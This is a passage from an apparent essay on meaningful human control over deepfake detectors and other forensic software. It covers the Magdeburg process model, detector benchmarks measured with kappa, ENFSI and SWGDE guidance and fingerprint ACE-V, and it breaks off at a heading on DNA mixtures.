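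Suppose a platform requires its reviewers to approve or reject each flag within 20 seconds. The bribery video lasts 40 seconds, so a reviewer watching at normal speed can see at most half of it before deciding. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds may be too little for epistemic access, and that a person with only a split second may also lose causal power. Twenty seconds might still be enough to clear an obvious false alarm, so this is a reasonable job for a human in the loop. With 20 minutes, the reviewer would probably make fewer mistakes but would still not control a forensic conclusion, because the platform has already chosen the classes and offers no "cannot tell" option, and no one will ask for the reviewer's reasons.

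An examiner who never runs the detector can still be fully in control, because she receives the score from a technician and decides how much weight to give it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control doesn't require operating a system directly or being close to it in time and space. They compare the people who use such systems to an airline pilot, who relies on engineers and inspectors but should establish before the flight whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to. The examiner similarly needs to know which copy of the video the technician used, which version of the software ran and how it performed on comparable files. If she receives only the number 0.91, she doesn't understand what it can show, whatever her authority. A case leader, who combines the findings of several examiners, depends on colleagues in a similar way.

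**The manager.** The manager who sets the threshold influences every case without deciding any of them, which is closer to the Expert Group's "human in command". At a threshold of 0.80, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine videos gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 19. If the manager raises the threshold to 0.90, and the detector then catches 80% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine videos, the likelihood ratio of a flag rises to 80. The bribery video, with its score of 0.91, is flagged at both thresholds, so an examiner who receives only the flag has to know which threshold was used. If she receives the score itself, its likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the threshold.

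Whether an expert who cannot interpret a model is in control depends on what she has to understand. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts tracking and tracing to research, requiring that a scientific tool meet standards its discipline accepts and that scientists be able to follow how it produced its result. He argues that an opaque model weakens control for some purposes and not for others. In cancer genomics, for example, biologists can't turn a large model into an explanation of how a tumour develops. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can check the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements without interpreting its internal workings.

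Deepfake detection is also classification, so an expert can learn how much weight to give a score by testing the detector. For the bribery video, she could record genuine clips on the same model of phone, make face swaps from some of them, and send all the clips through the same messaging app. This would also help show whether the detector relies on compression, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. A small test supports only a modest claim. If the detector flags none of 50 genuine clips, its actual false positive rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence. If it catches 95% of fakes, she should then not claim a likelihood ratio much above 16 for a flag.

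Even after testing the detector well, the examiner can't explain why it gave this particular video a score of 0.91, but she can explain her own conclusion by describing how she tested the detector and why she gave the score the weight she did. Whether that explanation is enough for a court is a legal question.

De Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo and colleagues (2023) present *ProtoExplorer*, a tool that lets an expert inspect and edit a detector of manipulated video. They complain that the rules of an open competition led to fully automated detectors with no room for expert input. The tool's detector compares fragments of a video with 40 short examples from its training videos, half genuine and half manipulated. An expert can see which examples a fragment resembles, delete or replace unhelpful ones, and immediately check how the change affects accuracy. This brings the expert closer to understanding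 an individual score, but each edit produces a slightly different detector that needs its own error rates. An expert who edits the detector after seeing how it scores the disputed video may also push it towards the answer she expects.

Ratti also warns that researchers who adopt machine learning may, without meaning to, favour the goals it serves well, such as prediction, over explanation, which their discipline had valued more. When choosing propositions, a forensic expert could likewise slip into asking whether a video is "fake or genuine" because those are the detector's classes, when the dispute is about one face in one scene.

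Software can act as a filter, narrowing down the evidence before an examiner sees it. For cases with many videos, de Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues treat selecting possibly manipulated fragments as the first step of the expert's work. Sterz and colleagues list such preselection among the things that can help an overseer, since it leaves more time for each item. But *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a study of authorship with generative AI, reports an argument by Pozzi and Santoni de Sio that a user's formal participation doesn't amount to meaningful control if the system systematically excludes preferences that the model can't recognise.

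If an automated filter screens 3,000 videos from a seized phone and has a 5% false positive rate, it will pass about 150 to the examiner even when all of them are genuine. The presence of flagged videos is therefore almost no evidence that the phone contains a fake. If the examiner finds no manipulation in those 150, she can defend that conclusion, but she can't conclude that the phone contains no manipulated videos, because software decided about the other 2,850. To control the wider conclusion, she needs access to the full collection, the power to change the filter or search without it, and test results showing what it tends to miss.

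### The expert's conclusion and the court's verdict

An expert who controls her conclusion does not control the verdict, because jurors weigh her conclusion with the other evidence. Suppose a video shows an official taking an envelope, and the expert reports a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a face swap. If two reliable witnesses saw the official take the envelope, a juror might put the odds of a swap at 1 to 20 before hearing her. Her evidence raises them to 3 to 20, a probability of about 13%. If border records instead place the official abroad that day, the juror might start at 4 to 1 and end at 12 to 1, or about 92%. The expert's conclusion is the same in both cases, but the jury would probably reach opposite views of the video.

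Jurors rarely calculate like this, but the arithmetic separates what the expert decides from what the court decides. The verdict also depends on matters outside her field. For example, the video may be genuine, but the cash it shows may be repayment of a loan. A judge can exclude her testimony and a jury can disbelieve it, but neither can make her hold a different opinion. The court needs to understand her well enough to disagree. If jurors accept her conclusion only because they can't follow her reasoning, they are relying on her much as an uncritical expert relies on a detector.

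### Control by degrees and by many people

Control comes in degrees, although the five conditions make it look like something a person either has or lacks. Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, and call an overseer effective when they are effective enough for the context. Ratti also describes a continuum. A forensic examiner with two days for the bribery video has more control than one with two hours, even if their job descriptions are identical.

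Researchers have begun looking for ways to measure such differences. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines behavioural data with questionnaires to assess how much control drivers have over partly automated cars. A laboratory could count how often its examiners disagree with the detector and ask whether they feel free to do so. The count would mean little unless the cases included known detector errors, since an examiner who always agrees with the detector may be deferring to it or may have seen only correct outputs.

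Another objection is that no single person controls the result. The developers chose the training data, a manager bought the software and set the threshold, a technician extracted the frames, and the lawyers framed the dispute. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* treats meaningful human control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and technology, from design to later review. Sterz and colleagues also allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk.

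These objections are correct for the result as a whole, but a laboratory can still assign roles decision by decision. For the bribery video, it can record who chose the copy for analysis, who set the threshold, who selected the propositions, who decided how much weight to give the score and who signed the conclusion. The manager then answers for the threshold and the examiner for the weight she gave the score. If she never had time to examine it properly, the record should include that and the name of whoever set the deadline. Compiling this record may also reveal that no one made a particular decision. For example, everyone may have used the messaging app's compressed copy because it was already in the folder, without anyone asking for the original.

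Each person listed as responsible for a decision also needs the means to make it. Otherwise, they may be blamed for something they could not control. Decisions that are sensible individually can still produce a bad result together, so someone also needs to be responsible for testing the whole process and have the authority to stop the laboratory from using it.

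## The two roles in a process model for deepfake detection

A laboratory can more easily record who made each decision if it assigns the roles before a case arrives. Researchers at Otto von Guericke University in Magdeburg have developed a process model for deepfake detection that assigns some of these roles. The model divides an investigation into phases, sorts the data into types, and breaks the software into processing components that each perform one step, such as cropping a face. A 2023 extension adds people to the components.

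The group began with a guide to IT forensics from the German Federal Office for Information Security, the national cybersecurity authority. According to Kraetzer and colleagues, one of its aims was to make practice more uniform across Germany's 35 police agencies. The office wrote the guide for hard disks, computer memory and network traffic, and last updated it in 2011. Stefan Kiltz, also at Magdeburg, and others extended it into the Data-Centric Examination Approach, which also covers physical traces that examiners digitise, such as fingerprints. The group then adapted this approach to images and video.

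### Six phases

For the video of the contractor and the city official, the six phases would run roughly as follows:

1. **Strategic preparation** takes place before there is a case. The laboratory chooses detectors, trains and tests them, sets thresholds, writes down the workflow, trains its staff and assigns responsibilities.
2. **Operational preparation** begins when the disputed video is on its way. The laboratory selects a suitable workflow from those it has prepared, without altering the evidence.
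3. **Data gathering** means acquiring and securing the evidence. An examiner might obtain the original file from the phone as well as the platform's compressed copy.
4. **Data investigation** means extracting what the later analysis needs, such as faces, metadata and detector scores.
5. **Data analysis** means examining the results in detail and comparing evidence from different sources. An examiner might check whether both copies of the video receive similar scores.
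6. **Documentation** runs alongside the other phases as a continuous record, and ends with a report for the court.

A Norwegian model that Kraetzer and colleagues use for comparison starts with identifying the evidence and leaves earlier preparation to separate measures. The German model seems better suited to assigning responsibility because it treats preparation as part of the investigation. If someone chose a bad threshold two years before anyone filmed the contractor, that is a fault within the investigation, and the record should show who chose it. The Magdeburg version also links the last phase back to the first, so whoever drafts the final report can suggest improvements to the prepared workflow.

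### Data types and processing components

*Forensic data model for artificial intelligence based media forensics* (Siegel, Krätzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced an eight-type classification of the data that a media investigation uses and produces, to make the decisions of AI systems easier to trace.

| Data type | Example for the bribery video |
|---|---|
| Digital input data | The file as the laboratory received it |
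| Processed media data | Extracted frames and cropped faces |
| Contextual data | The phone model, the resolution and the lighting |
| Parameter data | The number of frames to extract and the threshold of 0.80 |
| Examination data | The score of 0.91, or a mismatch between lips and speech |
| Model data | The trained neural network inside the detector |
| Log data | Memory use and disk errors |
| Chain of custody and report data | Time stamps, checksums that reveal any change to a file, and notes for the report |

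Each processing component has a name, a documented function and four connectors for input, output, parameters and log data. A component that relies on a trained network or a set of rules has a fifth connector for the model. A face cropper, for example, takes frames as input and outputs smaller images. Its parameters include the width of the margin around the face. The detector then takes those images, loads its trained network through the model connector and outputs a score. Contextual data can influence the parameters, so the cropper might use different settings for a dark video.

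This lets a second laboratory trace the 0.91 score back to the network, images and settings that produced it. The laboratory still cannot tell why the network gave that score, because the process model treats every component as a black box and records only its inputs and outputs.

### From a template to a case

In strategic preparation, the laboratory connects the components into a template. The template for a deepfake investigation might extract frames, find the face, run several detectors and merge their results. The laboratory tests each detector and the complete chain, and may have the whole procedure certified. It also prepares the documentation that such an investigation will need.

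When the bribery video arrives, the laboratory instantiates the template by loading the trained models and prepared settings and applying them to the file. For an audio dispute, it instantiates a different template. In either case, the examiner doesn't have to design a method while the prosecutor waits, and is less likely to choose one because it gives a welcome result.

Such preparation can help a method gain acceptance in court. Kraetzer and colleagues cite *United States v. Railey*, in which a federal court accepted a method that identifies a camera from characteristics of its sensor. A university group led by Jessica Fridrich had developed the method, and a partnership including the FBI and the US Air Force's research laboratories had turned it into a tool and evaluated it. The FBI's experts therefore had test results to present when the judge examined the method's reliability.

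### Who is in control and who is in the loop

In 2023, Krätzer and colleagues (the same group, with the first author's surname in its German spelling) assigned two human roles to the processing component. A human operator is in control of what the component does. A system administrator is in the loop on the infrastructure, reading the log data and responding to technical problems such as a failing hard disk.

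This is a much narrower use of "in the loop" than the usual one. A content moderator in the loop sees the detector's flags and can reject them, whereas the administrator in the Magdeburg model sees log data, which the group defines as having no relevance to the specific case. The logs will look normal if the detector flags a genuine video, but they should show if the disk fills up halfway through the frame extraction, so the administrator can prevent the detector from scoring half a video. This work is useful, but a laboratory that advertised "a human in the loop" because of it would mislead most readers. The administrator's role would not meet the Expert Group's definition either, since the administrator has no say over any classification.

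The role of the human operator varies with the component. Krätzer and colleagues give three examples:

- A quality-assurance lead defines the laboratory's internal testing strategy. In the group's own benchmark, this person also uses information about the videos to decide which ones to include.
- A media forensics expert examines the features that a detector relies on, such as how an eye opens and closes, and uses explainable-AI methods to understand its decisions.
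- A data scientist at a standards body such as NIST runs a benchmark and certifies the trained model.

Krätzer and colleagues point out that these people need different expertise and may have conflicting intentions. The quality-assurance lead might want to keep a detector the laboratory has already paid for, while the data scientist has no reason to care about the cost. Some conflict of this kind is useful because a person who trains a detector is poorly suited to certify it.

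### Control of a component and control of the conclusion

The three develop a detector, benchmark it and interpret the results. None of them signs a forensic conclusion. The diagram in which they appear shows a template during strategic preparation, when there is no defendant, disputed video or pair of propositions to compare.

Krätzer and colleagues describe established forensic process models as putting an expert in control of the investigation, which then leads to expert testimony. Their media forensics expert could later examine the bribery video and testify about it. But they describe this expert's role as studying features, and they don't add a separate role for weighing the findings or writing the report.

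In practice, one person can also control a component while another controls the conclusion. The operator of the face cropper may be able to change every setting and switch the component off without knowing that the defence alleges a face swap. The examiner from the previous section who never runs the detector controls the conclusion but no component.

A laboratory that adopts the model should therefore name a person responsible for the conclusion, as well as one for each component. In the German phases, the person responsible for the conclusion would weigh the examination data during data analysis and sign the report during documentation.

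The group's later work focuses more on the people who receive a result. *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 requirements for AI in deepfake detection, including that the people responsible for each phase of a system's life be identifiable and accountable. It also proposes asking operators whether they could explain a decision to another operator and to the person it affects, and an administrator who reads only logs could do neither.

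### Measuring agreement with kappa

The group's experiments show how much strategic preparation can decide before an expert opens a case. Most of the results use kappa, a measure that corrects accuracy for lucky guesses:

kappa = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means that every classification is correct, and 0 means that the detector does no better than chance. If 90 of 100 videos are fake and a program classifies all of them as fake, its accuracy is 90%, but the accuracy expected by chance is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. If half of the videos are fake, the accuracy expected by chance is 50%, so a detector with 75% accuracy has a kappa of 0.5.

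Kappa still depends on the proportion of fake videos in the test set. A detector that correctly classifies 68% of fakes and 68% of genuine videos has a kappa of 0.36 if half of the videos are fake. If 94% are fake, the same detector has a kappa of about 0.11. A laboratory shouldn't compare kappas from test sets with different proportions of fakes without allowing for this.

### Two more detectors and a worse result

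A forger who hides the traces that one detector relies on may leave others, so it helps to combine several detectors. Siegel and colleagues call this fusion. In 2021, they built three detectors from features that people can interpret: blinking, the texture of the mouth region, and the texture of the image foreground.

In 2022, Kraetzer and colleagues added two more detectors that also look at blinking. One uses six points around each eye to calculate how far it is open. The other uses a neural network to estimate the probability of a blink in each frame. The group's rule for research was to admit only detectors with a kappa of at least 0.4 in preparatory tests. They thought forensic casework should require well above 0.95. The new detectors reached 0.37 and 0.33, and the older blink detector reached 0.38, so all three were below the research limit. The group included them on purpose, to show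 what happens when a laboratory ignores such a rule.

They merged the detectors' results in two ways. In a majority vote, each detector has one vote. In weighted fusion, detectors with a higher kappa in preparation have more weight. The mouth detector, with a kappa of 0.89, received 37% of the total weight, and the other four received 14% to 18% each.

| | Three detectors | Five detectors |
|---|---|---|
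| **Majority vote** | kappa 0.725 (207 of 240 correct) | kappa 0.542 (185 of 240 correct) |
| **Weighted fusion** | kappa 0.808 (217 of 240 correct) | kappa 0.783 (214 of 240 correct) |

The numbers of correct classifications follow from the kappas, because exactly half of the 240 test videos were fake. With the two additions, the majority vote classified 22 fewer videos correctly, which is hard to attribute to chance. Weighted fusion classified only three fewer correctly, which could easily be chance.

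Suppose the mouth and foreground detectors classify the bribery video as fake and the old blink detector classifies it as genuine. The result is "fake" by two votes to one. If the two new blink detectors are added and agree with the old one, the result becomes "genuine" by three votes to two, even though those three votes are all based on the eyes. Kraetzer and colleagues think this probably explains the large drop. Weighting reduces this effect because the three blink detectors together have only 45% of the vote, while the mouth detector and any one of the others together have more than half.

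But the weights are only as reliable as the tests used to set them. In a broader benchmark a year later, the mouth detector's kappa was between 0.25 and 0.41. If its value in 2022 had been 0.41 and the others had stayed the same, the blink detectors would have held about 57% of the weighted vote, enough to outvote the other two again.

The preparatory tests also overstated how well the new detectors perform. On 5,349 other videos from the same research collection, Celeb-DF, their kappas were 0.02 and 0.04. The drop is partly due to the mix of videos, 94% of which were fake. But Kraetzer and colleagues also compared a fake with its source video and found almost identical blinking, so there was little for a blink detector to find. On an older collection with cruder fakes, the same detectors reached kappas of 0.55 and 0.43. A laboratory that had tested them only on the older collection would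 have admitted both under the group's rule.

### What the expert can still change

Suppose a laboratory has put the five-detector majority vote into its template, and the result for the bribery video is "genuine". The expert looks at the separate outputs and finds that the mouth and foreground detectors both classified the video as fake. She suspects that the three blink detectors have all missed the same thing.

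She can refuse to rely on the combined result, but she can't remove the two newest detectors and report "fake", because she would be choosing a method after seeing its answer. If the laboratory never tested the smaller combination, she also wouldn't have error rates for it. She could run a new benchmark, if the court's timetable allows, or rely on other evidence such as the metadata. She might also have to report that the detectors don't help.

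The laboratory could have given her a better option by testing both combinations in advance and writing down when to use each. For example, the template might exclude blink detectors for face swaps that reproduce the original person's blinking. An expert's power to discard an output is more useful if someone has already tested an alternative. That power also depends on the template keeping the separate outputs, since an expert who received only the word "genuine" would have no reason to suspect the blink detectors.

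### The 2023 benchmark

In 2023, Krätzer and colleagues tested the three original detectors on 7,986 videos from several research collections. Of these, 2,904 were unaltered, and the other 5,082 were copies the group had either converted to 15 frames per second or resized to a width of 480 pixels. They tried each detector with five classifiers, standard algorithms that assign a class based on measured features, and none was clearly better than the rest.

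The following results come from one of those classifiers, a decision tree, after training on unaltered videos only.

| Detector | Accuracy on unaltered videos | Accuracy on altered videos |
|---|---|---|
| Eye region | 73.55% (kappa 0.43) | 57.72% (kappa 0.12) |
| Mouth region | 69.90% (kappa 0.33) | 69.86% (kappa 0.11) |
| Image foreground | 71.83% (kappa 0.32) | 70.58% (kappa 0.11) |

The eye-region detector lost the most accuracy, perhaps because a blink lasts only a fraction of a second and a lower frame rate captures less of it. The other two lost little accuracy, but their kappas fell by about two-thirds. The accuracies and kappas are consistent only if more than two-thirds of the altered test videos were fake. If the share was five in seven, as the number of subsets suggests, a program that classified every altered video as fake would have been right 71% of the time, more often than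 any of the three detectors.

The alterations were mild. Messaging apps and social platforms routinely shrink videos, so the contractor's video may well have been altered similarly. Training on both altered and unaltered videos helped, and the eye-region detector then reached a kappa of 0.36 on a mixed test set. The choice of whether to include altered videos in training belongs to strategic preparation, and an expert who receives the finished detector can't change it during the case.

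The same applies to the choice of classes. Krätzer and colleagues also trained the detectors to distinguish six classes, one for genuine videos and one for each of five deepfake methods. The detectors didn't separate fake from genuine videos any better this way, and the foreground detector did considerably worse. But naming the likely method, such as a face swap in the bribery case, could help an expert justify a conclusion.

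The choice of videos also limits what an expert can say later. The group left out one collection because of its low resolution, although it had labels for gender and ethnic background. If someone at the bribery trial asked whether the detectors work equally well for everyone, the expert could not answer from this benchmark.

Krätzer and colleagues concluded that the promising results from 2021, the best of which was an AUC of 96%, were not reliable. (AUC is the ranking measure from the first section, on which guessing scores 50%.) The group never claimed that its detectors were the best available, so the 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest.

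### Newer detectors and newer fakes

More recent tests have used better detectors and more realistic material, but detectors still do worse on unfamiliar fakes than on familiar ones. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, as well as audio and images, that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or submitted to a detection website in 2024. Three open-source video detectors had AUCs between 87% and 96% on the test sets in their original publications, but between 50% and 63% on the new videos. The best commercial video detector had an AUC of 79% and classified 78% of the videos correctly.

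Further training on part of the collection raised the best open-source video detector to 75% accuracy, close to that of the commercial one. Chandra and colleagues infer that commercial developers may be ahead mainly because they have better training data. If so, choosing the data during strategic preparation would matter at least as much as choosing the detector.

They found that detectors were 31% less accurate on videos containing both a fake face and a real one, and still about 17% less accurate after further training. The bribery video falls into this group if someone swapped the official's face but not the contractor's. An expert who used the overall error rate would then overestimate the detector's accuracy on it.

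Chandra and colleagues estimate that forensic analysts would be at least 90% accurate on the same material, but they inferred this from how often the collection's labellers agreed with each other rather than measuring it. Two labellers can agree and both be wrong. The labellers could also search for the original video, consult fact-checkers and exclude items they couldn't settle, whereas the detectors had only the file. The estimate is therefore better evidence for giving analysts time and other sources than for relying on their judgment of the file alone.

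*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 173 political videos from social media. The best detector from a university or government had an AUC of about 74%. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but also struggled. Carefully adjusting the threshold could improve accuracy, but this took more expertise than an average user has. In the Magdeburg model, the quality-assurance lead would adjust the threshold before the case, and the chosen value would be recorded as parameter data.

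Fully generated video is even harder to detect. In *DF26* (2026), two detectors that analyse changes between frames had AUCs of 94.3% and 92.3% on an established collection of face manipulations, but 49.8% and 63.1% on video from newer generators. The drop may be partly due to a change in the task, since a detector that looks for traces of a swapped face may find none in a scene generated from scratch.

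*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on generated videos of crisis events. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine videos, the detectors caught on average 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. A flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 to 1.5, compared with 19 for the detector in the first section. It would be almost no evidence that a video was fake, and for some generators it would be slight evidence that the video was genuine.

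### Keeping a template up to date

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, argue that such failures are inherent in the usual way of building detectors. Developers train a detector once on a fixed set of fakes, and it starts to become outdated as soon as new generators appear. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells an alternative. The company runs a continuous competition in which some participants generate fakes and others submit detectors, and it uses the results to train new versions of its own product.

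In the company's test on fakes from generators absent from the oldest version's training data, the AUC for video rose from 86.4% to 93.6% over successive versions. Since the company was testing its own product, independent confirmation would be valuable. It also published an unflattering result on the videos from *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, where the product had an AUC of 82.2% but caught only 24% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. A flag at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of 24, which is considerable support for "fake". The absence of a flag has a ratio of about 0.77, so it hardly supports "genuine".

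Frequent detector updates are difficult for a forensic laboratory because the Magdeburg model relies on testing a template before anyone uses it in a case, and every new version of a detector is a new component with unknown error rates. If the laboratory keeps the old version, its test results remain valid for old fakes, but the detector may miss new ones. If it installs each update immediately, the detector may improve, but the expert can't say by how much or whether it has become worse at something.

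A workable compromise is to freeze a version, test it, use it for a limited period and then repeat the tests on its successor. Miyachi and Uys tested a version from 15 April 2026 and state that their commercial service ran that version at the time of publication, so that others could check the results. A laboratory needs the same assurance from any supplier. If a supplier changes the network without notice, the laboratory can't complete the "model data" entry in its records.

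The bribery video went to court eight months after the platform flagged it. If the supplier updated the detector in the meantime, the laboratory might now get a score of 0.55 instead of the platform's 0.91. Both scores could be correct outputs of the versions that produced them. The expert would have to find out which version performs better on videos like this one, and explain to the court why the same file received two different scores.

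## The expert's control in image, fingerprint and DNA procedures

The Magdeburg model assigns a person to each processing component but nobody to the forensic conclusion. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), an association of mostly national laboratories from 39 countries, assigns the conclusion to a case leader in its 2021 best practice manual for digital image authentication. The case leader chooses the tasks, gives each to one or more examiners, interprets their results and presents the conclusion in a report or in court. ENFSI offers its manuals as expert advice, not binding standards, and each laboratory writes its own step-by-step procedures.

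### Dividing the work on a disputed video

For the bribery video, the case leader would start with the propositions, for example that the video is a face swap or that it is a phone recording compressed by a messaging app. One examiner would then study the metadata, which ENFSI counts as auxiliary data (everything in the file except the pixels). Another would run the deepfake detector. A third would check the disputed frames by eye for signs that de Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues list, such as a wobbling face, blurred edges, missing facial features or overly smooth skin.

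The detector's score is therefore one finding by one examiner, who interprets it and reports how strongly it supports one proposition over the other. In the earlier example, a flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 3 after compression by a messaging app, so she might report weak support for a swap.

ENFSI warns that published tests usually differ greatly from casework. It suggests testing a method on material similar to the case and on other parts of the same image. The contractor's face allows an easy check here, because nobody claims it is fake. If the detector also scores his face at about 0.9, compression or lighting probably explains both scores. If his score is 0.2, the official's 0.91 deserves more attention, although one face is a very small sample for comparison.

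Examiners usually don't receive the background to the case. The juror in the earlier example put the odds of a face swap at 1 to 20 because two reliable witnesses saw the official take the envelope. An examiner who had heard about the witnesses might dismiss a blurred jawline as compression and report a likelihood ratio of 3 against a swap instead of 3 in favour. The juror would then move to odds of 1 to 60 instead of 3 to 20. The examiner and the juror would both have counted the witnesses' evidence, and nobody in court could tell.

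The case leader sees the case background, and ENFSI wants her to consider it. She needs some of it, such as the phone model and how the file reached the police. But a confession gives no information about the pixels, and it can sway her as easily as it could have swayed an examiner. The division of labour therefore protects the separate findings from bias more than it protects their combination. The case leader also decides which tests to commission, so if she is sure that the video is genuine, she might not ask for a detector at all.

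A detector's score can influence an examiner, just as knowing about a suspect's confession can. If she knows that the detector gave a video a score of 0.91, she may notice blurred edges that she would otherwise have ignored. The case leader would then treat the score and her finding as two independent pieces of evidence, even though the score influenced the finding. The laboratory can prevent this by withholding the score until she has written down what she sees.

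The case leader can rarely combine the findings by multiplying likelihood ratios. ENFSI recommends these ratios, with a graded scale that links numbers to phrases, but concedes that examiners often cannot assign a precise number to what they find in an image. Some methods give only qualitative results, and others lack suitable reference data. The case leader may have to combine a ratio of 3 from the detector, "moderate support" for a genuine recording from the metadata, and an inconclusive report on the frames. That leaves her a great deal of control, but another case leader could reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same three reports.

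The examiner who runs the detector should also send her test results to the case leader, who otherwise can't tell whether "weak support" is based on 50 test clips or 5,000.

Professionals who check media seem to want something similar. *Multimodale Deepfake-Erkennung in der Praxis* (Jarvers, Bezzaoui and Fegert, 2026) describes interviews with 15 German-speaking specialists from public administration, journalism, industry, security agencies and civil society. The specialists rejected unexplained outputs and labels of "real" or "fake". They asked for probabilities with reasons, to support their judgement rather than replace it. For court work, a likelihood ratio would still be preferable to a probability.

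In *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), the American counterpart to ENFSI's manual, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) also leaves the conclusion to a person. In separate guidance on admissibility, SWGDE expects examiners to have enough training and experience in image science to draw that conclusion. SWGDE defines staging as the physical alteration of a scene before anyone records it. If the contractor had handed the envelope to an actor made up to look like the official, a perfect detector would correctly classify the video as genuine even though the official was innocent.

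### What the laboratory has to test first

A laboratory has to know how far it can trust a detector before an examiner relies on it. ENFSI's *Best practice manual for the forensic examination of digital technology* (2015) separates functions from processes. A function is a single operation in a tool, such as extracting frames or computing a score. It counts as verified once the laboratory has formally checked that it works within known errors. Laboratories need to verify only the functions they use.

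A validated process is a whole procedure, including the human steps, that has met written requirements in tests. Suppose the requirement is to flag no more than 5% of genuine phone videos after compression by a messaging app. A process built on the detector above would fail, since it flags 30% of them. It might pass if the requirement covered only original files. An expert who tells a court that her process is "validated" therefore tells it very little unless she also says what the process was validated for. ENFSI wants laboratories to write the requirements without regard to any particular product, so that they don't buy a detector first and then base the requirements on its strengths.

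Examiners may also use a non-verified function, one that the laboratory hasn't formally checked, but they must justify the choice. If a verified function can do the same job, they must show that the non-verified one gives better results. If none can, they must examine the non-verified function in much more detail themselves. Once they use it regularly, the laboratory should verify it.

This exception matters for deepfakes, because a new generator may appear months before any laboratory has verified a detector for it. ENFSI accepts less stringent reports in urgent investigations, such as the search for a missing person at risk. In the bribery case, the police could use an unverified detector's score to decide whether to look for the original phone. The laboratory could then rely on verified methods in its report to the court, if it has suitable ones.

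An examiner can misread a detector's correct score, so ENFSI wants each laboratory to verify its methods regularly, on its own premises and with the examiners who will use them. Laboratories also run proficiency tests, in which examiners work on material whose true origin the organisers know. Fingerprint laboratories particularly need these tests. According to *Benchmarking of proficiency tests for the fingerprint field* (2025), European fingerprint laboratories have had to be accredited under the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 since 2015, and an ENFSI project has developed guidance on choosing proficiency tests.

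### A fingerprint from search to verification

Suppose the police find the envelope from the video, and it has a partial fingerprint that belongs to neither the contractor nor the official. They want to know who else handled the money. The examiner follows the four steps of ACE-V, with a database search after the first step.

In the analysis, the fingerprint examiner looks at where the ridges in the mark end or fork, and judges, usually from experience, whether it has enough clear and distinctive detail to be worth comparing. Swofford and Champod (2021) note in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* that fingerprint examiners often take no measurements and have no detailed standards for their conclusions. Examiners may therefore disagree with each other, or with their own earlier opinions, about a poor mark.

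If the mark is good enough, she enters it into an automated fingerprint identification system. The software compares its features with those of the recorded prints and returns a ranked list of candidates. Despite its name, the system doesn't identify anyone. In *First impressions matter*, Cole and Sola (2025) compare it to an internet search engine and point out that no vendor has claimed its system can determine the source of the partial marks found at crime scenes.

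The examiner then compares the mark with each candidate's print, detail by detail. In the evaluation, she concludes that the candidate left the mark, that he did not, or that she can't tell. A second examiner verifies the result by repeating the examination, ideally without knowing what the first one decided.

| Step | What the examiner decides | How the software has narrowed the choice |
|---|---|---|
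| Analysis | Whether the mark is good enough to compare | Not at all, unless software has already marked the features |
| Database search | Which features to enter | It leaves out anyone not in the database, any detail it cannot encode and any candidate below the cut-off |
| Comparison | Which details agree and which differ | She sees only the listed prints |
| Evaluation | Same source, different source or inconclusive | The list consists of the closest lookalikes |
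| Verification | Whether a second examiner agrees | The second examiner normally checks a candidate from the same list |

If the list has 20 places and the right person ranks 27th, the examiner can correctly rule out all 20 candidates and still miss him. She can say that none of these people left the mark, but not that its source is absent from the database. To say more, she would have to ask for a longer list or mark the features differently and search again.

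The search also affects how likely a closely matching candidate is to be the source. Suppose, with invented figures, that one finger in a million would agree with the mark as well as the top candidate's does, and that the database holds 10 million fingers, including the right one. About 10 wrong fingers would then agree equally well, so without other evidence the top candidate has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being the source. If the police had instead found the same man through the contractor's phone records and thought it as likely as not that he had left the mark, the same agreement would raise the odds that he left it from even to a million to one.

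Even when the likelihood ratio is a million, the probability that a man is the source depends on the prior odds. An examiner who reports that he is the source has therefore assumed those odds herself. This is dangerous with large databases because searching them is an effective way to find lookalikes, as the FBI learned in 2004 when it wrongly linked the lawyer Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid train bombings.

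In practice, fingerprint examiners don't have a figure like one in a million. Cole and Sola explain that for nearly a century examiners assumed that, beyond a certain amount of agreement, only one area of skin in the world could have left a mark. No research had established that amount, and examiners picked a number or relied on intuition. An examiner thus has almost complete authority over her conclusion but can say little about how often examiners are wrong about marks like the one in front of her. Such authority satisfies most of the conditions for human control even when the evidence is poor.

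Software could supply the missing figure by estimating how rare a given arrangement of ridges is. Cole and Sola trace three attempts:

- Britain's Forensic Science Service began work on a statistical model in the 1990s and later advertised it, but the organisation closed before anyone had used the model in a case.
- Researchers in Lausanne gave away a model with its own software, which was too difficult for many practitioners and came without regular technical support.
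- The US military's forensic laboratory released a free and usable tool called FRStat in the 2010s, and its experts testified about it in court.

Previous accounts mostly attributed the slow uptake to reluctant examiners and indifferent courts. Cole and Sola add more ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of large research collections, customers, training and software support. Most examiners have kept their control over the conclusion partly because nobody gave them a practical tool that could take on part of the decision.

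Standards bodies are still working on how examiners should justify their conclusions. OSAC (2025), the American organisation that coordinates forensic standards, announced a technical report on the reasoning behind fingerprint examinations. Its May 2026 bulletin listed drafts on expert testimony and on developing the ACE-V method as open for public comment.

### DNA mixtures

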